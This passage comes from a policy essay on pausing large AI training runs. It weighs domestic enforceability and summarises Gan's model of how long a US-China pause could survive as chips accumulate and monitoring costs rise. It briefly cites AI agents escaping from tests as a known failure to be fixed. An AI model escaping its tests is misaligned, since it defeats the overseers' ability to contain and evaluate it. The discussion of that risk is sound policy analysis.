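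Supporters of a pause can fairly say that a country need not solve all of this to stop the largest runs for a few months. Few companies can afford such runs, their data centres are visible, and their employees would notice a violation. Regulators could require a fix for a known failure, such as agents escaping from tests, while researchers worked on better measures. I expect a domestic pause like this would be enforceable if the president supported it. A pause lasting years would give companies much more time to find cheaper training methods, relabel their work or move it abroad.

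### How long could rivals trust each other?

The United States and China could agree to pause if each could detect the other's cheating early enough to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long such an agreement might last. In its main example, the follower starts six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because about 81% of the follower's early progress comes from learning what the leader has already discovered, and less remains to learn as the gap closes.

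If both countries stop, each still has a reason to advance in secret. Monitoring deters this only if the other country can discover the cheating and restart its work before it falls behind. In Gan's model, both countries keep to the agreement when the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

The agreement becomes harder to maintain because the countries keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a country that starts cheating later can cross the same gap faster. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months after two years. At 18.9 months into the pause, it drops below 6.89 months, the point past which the burden of the necessary monitoring outweighs the benefit of cooperation.

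Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to 31.8 months, while doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the first day. If both countries also carried out verified safety research at the original monitoring cost, the agreement would last 25.5 months. A more equal rival would be harder to deter from cheating. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

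Gan calls the calibration illustrative, and these dates are not forecasts. He assumed values for what each country would gain from cooperating, and took several other figures, including the six-month lag, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The model also leaves out the risk that inspectors would learn military secrets, which could make a government refuse inspections whatever it was offered in return. Researchers Gan cites think this risk explains why arms control agreements are so rare.

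The mechanism is more convincing than the dates. As long as computing power keeps growing, a secret programme becomes more dangerous even if neither country has advanced openly. The two governments could slow that growth by limiting new chips as well as training, which would also leave inspectors fewer chips to count.

The AI Futures Project's proposal, Plan A, would have inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and would have the two countries pause from 2035 to 2040. That is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. A shorter pause would be easier to maintain but would give researchers less time to learn how to control the systems that companies were waiting to build.
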